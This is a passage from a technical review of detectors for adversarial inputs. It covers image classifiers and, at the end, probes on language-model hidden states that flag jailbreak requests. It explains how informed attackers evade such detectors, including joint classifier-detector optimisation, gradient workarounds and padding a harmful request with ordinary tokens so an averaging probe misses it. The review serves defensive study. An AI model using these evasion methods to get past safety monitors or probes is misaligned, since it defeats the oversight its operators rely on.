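The distance to a mean works badly when a label's representations form several groups, for example because the label "dog" covers close-ups and whole animals. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, instead compare a new input with every training image that has the predicted label. If φ(x) is the representation in the last hidden layer, their score is

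K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖²/σ²).

The sum runs over those training images xᵢ. Each image contributes almost 1 if it is very close to x and almost nothing if it is far away, so a low total means that few of them are near x. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly an image's contribution falls with distance.

In the next table, an ordinary picture is at distances 0.5, 1 and 1 from three training images, and a suspicious picture is at distances 3, 3 and 4.

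| Bandwidth σ | Score of ordinary picture | Score of suspicious picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

If the bandwidth is too small, every new picture looks isolated, and if it is too large, the two pictures look almost equally normal. A common solution is to choose the bandwidth that gives the training data the highest likelihood. More training data allow a smaller bandwidth.

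Feinman and colleagues point out that density works best when an altered picture ends up far from other pictures with the label the network gave it, and can fail when it lands close to them. They therefore added a second measurement for networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of hidden units during training. They leave dropout on after training, run the network 50 times on the same picture and measure how much the outputs vary. Large variation suggests that the network's prediction is uncertain. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of attacks and defences, describes the dependence on dropout as a serious limitation because newer networks often use other techniques.

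The researchers combined both measurements in one detector and tested it on three datasets. The legitimate pictures included copies with random noise of the same size as the attacks, so the detector could not succeed by flagging every disturbance. The table shows the AUROC.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 0.906 | 0.722 | 0.890 |
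| Repeated steps until the label changes | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| Repeated steps far beyond that point | 0.821 | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| Changes to the most influential pixels | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.928 |

The AUROC for all attacks combined was 0.926 on digits, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on house numbers. These were good results in 2017, but AUROC doesn't measure the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate.

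The two versions of the repeated-step attack show why the researchers needed both measurements. When the attack on CIFAR-10 continued long after the label changed, the network was more uncertain about the altered picture than about the original in only 4% of cases, so a filter based on uncertainty alone would have let these pictures through more readily than real ones. But their density was lower than the original's in 98.8% of cases, probably because the attack kept increasing the classifier's error and moved the representation past the region where ordinary pictures of the wrong label lie. An attacker who also monitors the density can stop earlier. Carlini and Wagner evaded this detector within months.

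Feinman and colleagues describe their method as independent of the attack. This is true of the density and uncertainty measures, but they trained the detector that combines the two on adversarial pictures from the same kinds of attack used in the test. The table therefore doesn't show how well the combined detector would do against a new kind of attack.

### Nearest neighbours at every layer

In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel proposed a method called Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which looks at the labels of nearby training images as well as their distance. At each layer, it finds the k training images whose representations are closest to the new image's. It then counts how many of them have a label other than the predicted one:

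α(x) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label differs from the predicted label.

Suppose a network calls an altered panda a gibbon, and the filter looks up five neighbours at each of three layers.

| Layer | Neighbours labelled "panda" | Neighbours labelled "gibbon" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 5 |

The score is 5 + 3 + 0 = 8. To judge whether 8 is high, the method compares it with the scores of held-out legitimate images. If only 2 of 1,000 such images score 8 or more, the label "gibbon" gets a credibility of 0.2%, and a filter would reject the image.

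A filter that used only the third layer would have missed the attack, because all five neighbours there are gibbons. The early layers reveal the attack because the picture still resembles a panda there. An analyst can also check this score more easily than a Mahalanobis distance, since the filter can display the neighbours.

The method needs no examples of attacks, but it needs a lot of computation. Sotgiu and colleagues note that it has to compare each new input with all the training data at several layers. For 50,000 training images and a layer of 512 values, that means 25.6 million subtractions per layer, while a box monitor with one box per label would need 1,024 comparisons. Approximate nearest-neighbour search reduces the computation, but the operator still has to store representations of the training data.

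### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma et al., 2018) also uses distances to neighbours, but to estimate how many dimensions the data seem to have around an input. If points cover a flat surface evenly, doubling the radius around one of them quadruples the number of neighbours within it. If they fill a solid evenly, the number grows eightfold. In m dimensions the factor is 2ᵐ, so m can be estimated from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius.

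The usual estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from the input to its k nearest neighbours, with r_k the largest:

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_k)].

| Distances to four neighbours | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.9, 0.95, 0.98, 1 | 23 |

A high estimate means that the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. The estimate depends only on the ratios between the distances, so doubling them all doesn't change it. Ma and colleagues expected high values for adversarial inputs because such inputs lie beside the region of normal data, where they can deviate in many directions, while normal inputs vary in only a few. The method computes the estimate at each hidden layer and uses the results to separate adversarial inputs from normal ones.

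The first results looked promising for several attacks, including the single gradient step and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, soon reported problems on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When they varied how confidently the altered pictures fooled the classifier, they found limits to what the estimates could distinguish. The estimates were also ineffective against pictures prepared on a different network. None of these attacks took the detector into account, so an attacker with a substitute model could have passed this filter without knowing it existed.

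### Deep Neural Rejection

Sotgiu and colleagues' detector, Deep Neural Rejection, combines several layers and needs no examples of attacks. It uses support vector machines (SVMs), a type of classifier, in two stages. One SVM per layer predicts the label from that layer's hidden values. Another SVM combines the scores from all the layers into one score for each label. The system accepts the label with the highest combined score only if that score exceeds a threshold.

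These SVMs compute each score as

g(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b,

where z is the list of numbers the SVM receives, the zᵢ are training examples, γ plays the role of the bandwidth, and b is a constant. The terms have the same shape as in the kernel density, but training determines a weight wᵢ for each example. Far from all training data, every term is close to zero and no label receives a high score. An ordinary softmax classifier lacks this property, because its confidence can keep rising as an input moves away from the data.

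The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using three layers of each network. They set the threshold to reject 10% of unaltered test images, which is a high false-alarm rate for a filter that checks every input. They compared the system with an undefended network and with an earlier detector that applied a single SVM to the last layer.

Unlike most first tests of hidden-layer detectors, the test of Deep Neural Rejection and a detector that used only the last layer included an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. The attack lowered the score of the correct label and raised the score of the highest-scoring wrong label, but it was not designed to cause rejection. Small changes to the images made both detectors reject more of them, because the altered images' representations lay far from the training data. With larger changes, the representations lay among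 those of ordinary images with another label, and the detectors stopped detecting the altered images. Both detectors did better than no defence, and Deep Neural Rejection did slightly better than the last-layer detector.

Accuracy under attack is the share of altered images that the system either rejected or labelled correctly, so it is not a detection rate. For some sizes of change, the one-layer detector rejected more images, but Deep Neural Rejection had the higher accuracy because it more often gave the right label to the altered images it accepted.

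### Detectors trained on examples of attacks

Another approach treats detection as a classification problem instead of describing normal data. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector network to a hidden layer of an image classifier and trained the detector to tell normal images from adversarial ones. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports that this detector received about 16,000 hidden values and recognised 77% to 100% of adversarial images when the attack changed images by the same amount as in training.

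Such a detector can learn to ignore rare but harmless images, which an anomaly score flags. It can also learn patterns that no simple formula describes. But Feinman and colleagues object that its training data contain only an unknown fraction of all possible attacks. A slightly changed attack may produce images unlike any in the training data. An anomaly score doesn't depend on past attacks, but it misses every attack whose hidden values look normal.

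SafetyNet, also from 2017, is designed to make the detector harder to attack. According to *Adversarial Examples*, it rounds each hidden value to one of a few levels and trains an SVM on the codes. An attacker then has to search among discrete codes instead of following a gradient. He et al. overcame the same obstacle when attacking feature squeezing.

Manohar-Alers and colleagues reduced the hidden values to 176 summary statistics and trained a second network on them to decide whether an image is clean and, if not, which kind of attack produced it. Many of the statistics count how many values in a layer lie far below or far above their usual level, because attacks tend to change those counts. On CIFAR-10 with eleven attacks, the detector recognised 96% of adversarial images and 93% of clean ones. After the researchers grouped similar attacks, it also named the right group in 93.5% of cases.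 An operator could use the group to choose a response, such as a repair step that suits those attacks.

All eleven attacks appeared in both training and testing, and none was designed to evade the detector. Manohar-Alers and colleagues say the detector still needs to be tested against an attacker who knows the system. They also argue that a company could run it out of public view, and that an attacker would need both the model and its training data to rebuild the detector.

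Some anomaly scores overlap with trained detectors because they also learn from attacks. Feinman and colleagues used attacks to learn how to combine density and uncertainty, and the Mahalanobis detector's layer weights are learned the same way. Wójcik and colleagues tested detection with and without attack data using the same autoencoders, training one version on normal and adversarial images and the other on normal images alone. They call the second more realistic because an operator usually doesn't know which attack to expect.

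### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still improving the Mahalanobis score. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses faulty training data. Suppose a hidden value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but 1% of the training inputs have a faulty value of 50. The standard deviation then rises to about 5, and a limit at three standard deviations above the mean moves from 3 to almost 16. The detector would accept many inputs it should flag.

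To fix this, they estimate the mean and covariance from the part of the data that fits together most tightly. One version leaves out whole inputs, often about a quarter of them. The other leaves out single hidden values, so that one faulty value doesn't force them to discard the input's other values. They also give each label its own covariance matrix but let the labels share some of its structure. They first compress the hidden values into fewer numbers with a random projection, because these matrices are hard to estimate for long lists of values.

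Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, using a single gradient step, repeated gradient steps, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10, their method matched or beat the older detectors against the single-step and repeated-step attacks. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than Lee and colleagues' 2018 method against DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Zhang and colleagues suspect that estimating so many covariance matrices made the scores unstable. They also tested larger photographs altered with Diff-PGD, an attack based on an image generator.

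The same framework separates human answers from text written by GPT-5.4 with an AUROC of 0.969. But with human text as the normal data, it would also flag a harmless machine-written letter.

All the image attacks in the 2026 study and in the 2025 tests of FeatureLens targeted the classifier and not the detector. Both sets of results therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the filter, or who know about it but don't adapt. A harder test of Zhang and colleagues' detector would use an attack that fools the classifier while keeping the hidden values close to the mean for the wrong label.

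## Attacks on hidden-layer detectors by those who know them

A network computes all its hidden values from the input, so an attacker can change them indirectly by changing the input. Anyone with a copy of the network can change some pixels, see how the hidden values respond, and adjust the pixels again. As with range checks, an attacker who knows the detector can search for a picture that the detector accepts and the classifier mislabels. How hard the search is and how much the picture has to change depend on the detector.

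### Copying another picture's representation

Small changes to the pixels can be enough to copy a representation. Suppose an invented layer computes two hidden values from four pixels:

h₁ = a + b − c − d and h₂ = a − b + c − d.

If all four pixels of a panda picture are 0.5, both hidden values are 0. Suppose a typical gibbon picture has hidden values (0.2, 0). Raising pixels a and b by 0.05 and lowering c and d by 0.05 gives the panda picture those same values. With 400 pixels in the same pattern, a change of 0.0005 per pixel would be enough.

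Real networks have many layers, so the attacker follows gradients instead of solving equations. Sabour and colleagues did this in 2016. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes their method. The attacker picks an original picture x and a target picture xₜ with a different label, then looks for the x′ that

minimises ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(xₜ)‖² such that ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε.

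Here f_l(x) is the representation at layer l, and the condition limits how much any single pixel can change. The altered picture still looks like x, but its hidden values resemble those of xₜ. The researchers converted these hidden values back into images, which resembled the target pictures.

A detector that uses only layer l then receives almost the same numbers from the altered panda as from an ordinary gibbon. If the match is close enough, any score computed from that layer, such as the Mahalanobis distance or the kernel density, will be almost the same for both pictures. Detectors that use several layers make the attack harder, because the attacker has to match several representations at once.

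### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

The attacker does not need to copy a whole representation, because the detector accepts any picture whose anomaly score is below the threshold. The attacker can compute the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels and use it to lower the score while fooling the classifier.

Carlini and Wagner did this with ten detectors in 2017. Their basic attack looks for the x′ that minimises

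‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where ℓ(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of the wanted label, −κ).

The network computes these scores before softmax. If "panda" scores 9 and "gibbon" scores 6, and the attacker wants "gibbon", ℓ is 3. With κ = 0, ℓ stops falling once the two scores are equal, and the attack then only reduces the size of the change. With κ = 5, ℓ keeps falling until "gibbon" leads by 5, and researchers call the result a high-confidence adversarial input. The constant c balances the two goals. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the attack changes the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a suitable value by repeatedly halving the range.

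An attacker adds a second penalty to evade a detector. For the kernel-density detector of Feinman and colleagues, this penalty is positive until the altered picture has a higher density than half of the training pictures. The picture then passes any threshold that accepts at least half of ordinary pictures.

If the detector is a network itself, the attacker can merge it with the classifier. Let D(x) be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags x. Carlini and Wagner add one more label, "adversarial", with the score

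(D(x) + 1) · (highest score of any ordinary label).

Suppose "gibbon" has the highest ordinary score, 8. If D(x) is 0.5, "adversarial" scores 12, so the combined network outputs "adversarial". If D(x) is −0.5, "adversarial" scores 4, so the network outputs "gibbon". Any attack that makes this combined network output "gibbon" has fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

### Results for ten detectors

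The ten detectors came from the first seven papers to propose detecting adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner tested them on handwritten digits, which their network labelled with 99.4% accuracy, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 91.5%. They measured the size of each change to an image as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The changes that fooled the undefended digit network had an average size of 2.05.

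Three of the detectors use a second network or an additional label. Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites each image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Two are statistical tests, and two check whether the label stays the same when the network is randomly changed or the image is blurred.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
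|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an additional label "adversarial" | flags 98.5% on digits | always evades; distance 2.26 on digits |
| Second network that examines the image | flags 98% on digits | always evades; distance 2.31 on digits |
| Second network that examines a hidden layer | flags 81% on photographs, at 28% false alarms | evades; distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 on photographs |
| PCA of the image | works on digits, not on photographs | evades by leaving the last patterns unchanged |
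| Classifier restricted to the first PCA patterns | no separate test | needs less change than for an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of hidden layers | first stage flags 62% on digits, at 37% false alarms | no separate test |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | fails on both datasets | no separate test |
| Kernel density in the last hidden layer | works on digits, not on photographs | evades; distance 3.81 on digits |
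| Variation of the output under dropout | flags 75% on digits, 95% on photographs | evades in 98% of cases; distance 3.68 on digits |
| Blurring the image | corrects 80% of narrowly mislabelled digits | needs no larger change |

Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker was unaware of them. One reason is that the designers had used weaker attacks. The detector that Metzen and colleagues attached to a hidden layer caught 99% of pictures made with simple attacks, but Carlini and Wagner's best copy of it caught only 81% of the pictures they made and raised false alarms on more than a quarter of ordinary photographs. The detector that applies PCA to hidden layers accepts a picture only if every stage accepts it, so false alarms accumulate. The full chain of stages rejected 92% of ordinary digits and 98% of ordinary photographs.

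PCA of the image seemed to detect attacks largely because the digit images have blank margins. The last 74 of the 784 principal components describe these margins and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. Ordinary attacks brighten the edges slightly, which makes these components stand out. Photographs have no blank margins, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between altered and unaltered photographs under this test.

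Kernel density detection also worked less well on photographs than on digits. In 80% of cases, the altered photograph had a higher density than the original, so the detector would have scored it as less suspicious. On digits, evading the detector took nearly twice the usual change, enough that people could begin to notice it.

Carlini and Wagner considered only the dropout detector not completely broken. Their first informed attack used the merged network described above, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The detector measures variation in the network's output. This variation depends on softmax probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no constant c balanced the attacker's goals. They then sampled several versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for an image that all of them labelled as the attacker wanted,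 because the output hardly varies when every version agrees. This attack succeeded in 98% of cases. On photographs the change had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but it was still invisible.

A designer who tested only the first attack would have concluded that dropout stopped most informed attackers. The detector was the same in both tests, but the result depended on the penalty the attacker chose.

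Keeping the detector secret helped little. To test attackers with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner usually split the training data in half, trained one system on each half, and gave the attacker only the first system. Against the classifier with the additional label, 98% of the attacks on the first system also worked on the second, with changes only 4% larger than those needed for an undefended network. On digits, 84% of attacks on the hidden-layer network transferred, and 98% did when the attacker accepted changes 28% larger. Against kernel density, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge.

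### Rules for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner drew five rules from these results. Among other things, researchers should use the strongest known attacks, show that their detector withstands an attacker who knows how it works, test on more than handwritten digits, and publish their code. The designers of seven of the ten detectors had not published theirs.

The fifth rule is to report detection rates together with false-alarm rates, preferably the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Accuracy alone can hide the difference between a useful detector and a useless one. If half of the test pictures are adversarial, a detector that flags 20% of them and no ordinary pictures is 60% accurate. A detector that flags every adversarial picture and 80% of the ordinary ones is also 60% accurate.

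Some researchers still skip the test with an informed attacker, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues did in 2026.

### When a failed attack proves little

It is hard to show that a defence withstands informed attackers, because a failed attack may simply have been a bad one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that their designers claimed could withstand fully informed attackers. Seven made gradients useless to the attacker in some way. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, with changes to the input no larger than the designers had allowed.

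Rounding makes gradients useless, as in the attack on feature squeezing. An attacker can get around this by running the real defence forwards but computing the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. The gradient is then slightly wrong but still useful over many steps. One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, and its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth substitute for that step and reduced the accuracy to 0% with changes of the same size. The same method should help against detectors such as SafetyNet, which rounds hidden values.

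The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality was among the seven. Ma and colleagues, who proposed it, had argued that it was hard to evade after failing to evade it themselves. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without targeting it, using high-confidence adversarial pictures made for the undefended classifier. Changes of at most 0.031 per pixel value reduced the accuracy of the defended CIFAR-10 network to 5%. This agrees with the findings of Lu, Chen and Yu.

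The researchers also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random search finds adversarial inputs where gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate, or unlimited changes don't raise it to 100%.

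None of these should happen if the attack works properly. For instance, an attacker who can change the image without limit can always replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

These results all concern particular detectors, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt that a better score would succeed. He proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, which researchers have tried to build for years with limited success.

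The proof treats the classifier and its filter as one system, called a detector, which returns either a label or a rejection. The detector is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it gives x the right label and also rejects or correctly labels every input within distance ε of x. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly altered picture x̂, it works as follows:

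1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input. If there is none, guess.

This classifier is right whenever x̂ lies within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input x′ first. But then

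d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so the detector, which accepted x′, must have labelled it correctly too.

A number line illustrates the factor of two. Suppose an ordinary panda picture lies at 0, and the detector labels pictures "panda" up to 1, rejects everything from there to 4, and labels pictures "gibbon" beyond 4, so it is robust at distance 4. If the attacker moves the picture to 2, the classifier searches from 0 to 4 and can find only pandas, but if the attacker moves it to 3, the classifier searches from 1 to 5 and may return a gibbon.

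Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects every input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. It also rejects some ordinary pictures, because the classifier isn't robust on all of them.

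### What the proof leaves open

The search in the second step may be impossible in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if ε/2 allows each value to move by up to four brightness levels in either direction, there are 9^3,072 candidates, or about 10^2,931. For a neural network, no known method reliably finds an accepted input among them in a reasonable time.

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, because an efficient detector could exist even if every efficient classifier failed. The mere existence of a robust classifier would not be surprising, since human vision seems to be one.

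The theorem does establish that a robust detector contains the information needed for a robust classifier, with no additional training data. Whether this should make us sceptical of claimed robust detectors depends on whether unlimited computation at the time of use would make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr suspects that it would not, but says the answer is unknown. His evidence is that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training pictures but does much worse on new ones, which suggests that robustness is limited by data rather than computation.

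The proof also requires a proper distance between inputs. It covers faint changes to a picture but not visible patches stuck on an object, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the inequality the proof uses. It has little bearing on flow records either, because the attacker can often ignore the distance from the original.

### Comparing published claims

The theorem allows a quick check of any detector's reported results. Subtracting the detector's false-alarm rate, the share of attacks it misses and its ordinary error rate from 100% gives a lower limit on the accuracy that the slow classifier would have at half the distance. For one CIFAR-10 detector from 2021, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, so the limit is 56%. The best classifier known to Tramèr reached only 10% at that distance.

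He applied the check to 14 published detectors. The table shows the results for several that appear earlier in this report and for one of the two whose claimed performance was no better than what classifiers had already achieved.

| Detector | Images | Accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Digits | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis score | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |
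| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | at least 67% | 54% |
| A statistical test by Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 66% | 79% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time, but none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr notes that later tests completely broke many of these detectors. Those tests include Carlini and Wagner's and a study of thirteen defences that he and three colleagues published in 2020.

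Many of the papers reported only how well their detector recognised certain fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those figures as if they held for every attack of the same size. His comparison therefore doesn't refute a designer who claimed only to catch careless attackers. It is most useful for the several papers that did test informed attacks. One paper claimed that its detector for digits could withstand changes of up to 8.9 in Euclidean distance, but the average digit lies closer than that to some image of a different digit, which an attacker could have submitted instead.

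### Detection with a proof

For a few detectors, an algorithm can prove that no change to a given picture, up to a certain size, will produce a wrong label that the detector accepts. This guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the change. Tramèr compares one such detector, by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, with a classifier by Zhang and colleagues that has a similar guarantee, using results for both on CIFAR-10.

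| Largest change per value, detector | Pictures with a guarantee | Largest change per value, classifier | Pictures with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

Letting the system reject inputs roughly doubles the change it can withstand, as the theorem predicts, and this detector is efficient enough to use. But against changes of size 8/255, it offers no guarantee for 63% of pictures. Some of those may still be safe, since the proof method can fail even when no attack would succeed.

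Deep Neural Rejection offers no guarantee, but its designers tested it against an attacker who knew the defense. Its gain over an undefended network is modest enough that it doesn't imply an improbably robust classifier.

### A verifier trained against informed attackers

If detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, one option is to build the detector out of a robust classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) do roughly this in *Learning to Verify*. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a copy, the verifier, on pictures that fool the classifier and are also designed to mislead the verifier. The verifier learns to give these pictures their original labels.

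When the system is in use, the anomaly score is

A(x) = 1 − (verifier's probability for the classifier's label).

If the classifier labels an image "gibbon" and the verifier assigns that label a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. Each label has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of ordinary images with that label are flagged.

The researchers attacked this system and several older detectors, using a separate attack aimed at each detector's score. They used CIFAR-10, house numbers and STL-10, a set of photographs with fewer labelled examples. The table gives detection rates for pictures that fooled the classifier. Except where the first column lists different settings, the attacker could change each value by up to 8/255 and the false-alarm rate was 5%.

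| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Verifier, at 1% false alarms | 21.5% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| Verifier, attack limited by Euclidean distance | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Classifier trained on hidden values | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two older hidden-layer detectors did worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.0055, so an altered picture looked more normal than a randomly chosen ordinary one in more than 99% of comparisons. The version tested ignores correlations between hidden values, so the full score might have done somewhat better.

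The verifier still detected 39% to 47% of attacks, which is a real improvement, though it missed more than half. Its results also pass Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, it had 5.6% false alarms, 57.2% of attacks accepted and 7.0% ordinary errors. These rates imply an accuracy of about 30% at half the distance, far below the 79% that classifiers had already reached.

Nearly all of the protection comes from training against informed attacks. Without it, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01, and 99.8% of attacks passed. During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also made the altered pictures imitate the hidden values typical of the wrong label. This improved the verifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures, but the detector caught fewer attacks. The finished detector compares the outputs of two classifiers, one of which is robust, and doesn't examine hidden values.

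The protection is also narrow. The verifier was trained on attacks that limited the change to each pixel value. On two of the three datasets, it caught fewer than 3% of attacks that instead limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

### A more favourable result and a possible weakness

The same researchers report much better results for a detector that does use hidden layers. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses the fact that a hidden-layer detector stops working when its operator replaces the classifier, because the new network computes different hidden values. It keeps the part of the detector that compares four stages of the network, and trains small adapters to translate the new network's hidden values into a form this part can use. The old network has to keep running alongside the new one, which adds computation for every input.

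The researchers tested the adapted detector with four attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. Its average AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network and 0.299 for the old detector reused without adapters. The researchers don't report detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the verifier's 39%. At a fixed threshold, the adapted detector was right 70.8% of the time.

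An AUROC of 0.877 is surprisingly high for a detector that, unlike the verifier, was trained only on attacks against the classifier. In *Learning to Verify*, detectors trained or calibrated without informed attacks had AUROCs between 0.005 and 0.37. The designs differ, but the attacks on this detector may also have been weaker. The single gradient step lowered the AUROC to 0.836, while an attack with 100 steps lowered it only to 0.912. This resembles the first warning sign listed by Athalye and colleagues, although some of the single-step pictures may have been hard to detect because they barely affected the classifier.

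One possible cause is that the attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Such an attack can keep increasing the classifier's error long after the label has changed, and evade the detector less well as a result. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by capping the classifier goal with κ and searching for the constant c. Repeating the test with this cap and several weights would show how much of the 0.877 remains.

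## Filters on the hidden states of language models

An attack on a language model can be written in fluent, ordinary sentences, which a perplexity filter lets through. For example, someone might ask for help breaking into a computer. Developers train language models to refuse such requests, and a prompt written to get an answer anyway is called a jailbreak.

For this reason, most filters on language models look for harmful content instead of anomalies. Developers collect prompts, label each one harmful or harmless, and train a probe, a small classifier that receives the language model's hidden states. Like the image detectors trained on examples of attacks, a probe can learn to pass harmless inputs that are rare, but it may miss kinds of harm that its examples don't cover.

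Probes need very little computation because the language model has already computed the hidden states. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

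### From token scores to a score for the whole prompt

At each layer, a language model computes one list of hidden values for every token. A linear probe multiplies these values by learned weights and adds up the results, which gives each token a score:

sⱼ = w · xⱼ.

Here xⱼ is the list of hidden values for token j, and w is the list of weights. The simplest way to score a whole prompt of n tokens is to average:

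score = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n + b.

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low.

A filter that averages a probe's scores over all tokens can miss a harmful request padded with ordinary text, and perplexity filters have the same weakness. For example, suppose a probe reads two hidden values per token, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero, and the filter flags prompts whose average score is above 0. A token with hidden values (3, 1) scores 5, and one with (0, 1) scores −1. If all 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5, the filter flags the request when it is sent alone. If the attacker adds 980 ordinary tokens that each score −1, the average falls to (100 − 980)/1,000 = −0.88, and the prompt passes.

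Researchers have tried several alternatives to the plain average. An attention probe computes a weighted average,

score = (a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ)/(a₁ + … + aₙ),

in which the weight aⱼ also depends on the token's hidden values, so the probe can learn to give suspicious tokens more influence. A maximum-based probe uses only the highest token score. A third kind averages every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The table applies all four methods to the example, with an attention probe that gives tokens with positive scores 20 times the weight of others.

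| Prompt | Average | Attention | Maximum | Highest average of 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone, 20 tokens | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Same request in a prompt of 1,000 tokens | −0.88 | 0.74 | 5 | 5 |
| Same request in a prompt of 100,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.98 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 4 by chance | −1.00 | −0.90 | 4 | −0.5 |

The attention probe catches the request among 1,000 tokens but misses it among 100,000, because so many ordinary tokens outweigh it. The maximum score doesn't change however much text the attacker adds. But a single odd token can trigger a false alarm, and long prompts contain more odd tokens. If one harmless token in a million scores too high by chance, about 0.1% of prompts with 1,000 tokens trigger a false alarm, compared with about 59% of prompts with 900,000 tokens. Averaging scores over ten tokens removes an isolated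 spike but preserves the high score of a harmful passage.

### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe running into these problems at Google DeepMind when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because security defenders ask similar questions, and ordinary programming requests also look somewhat similar.

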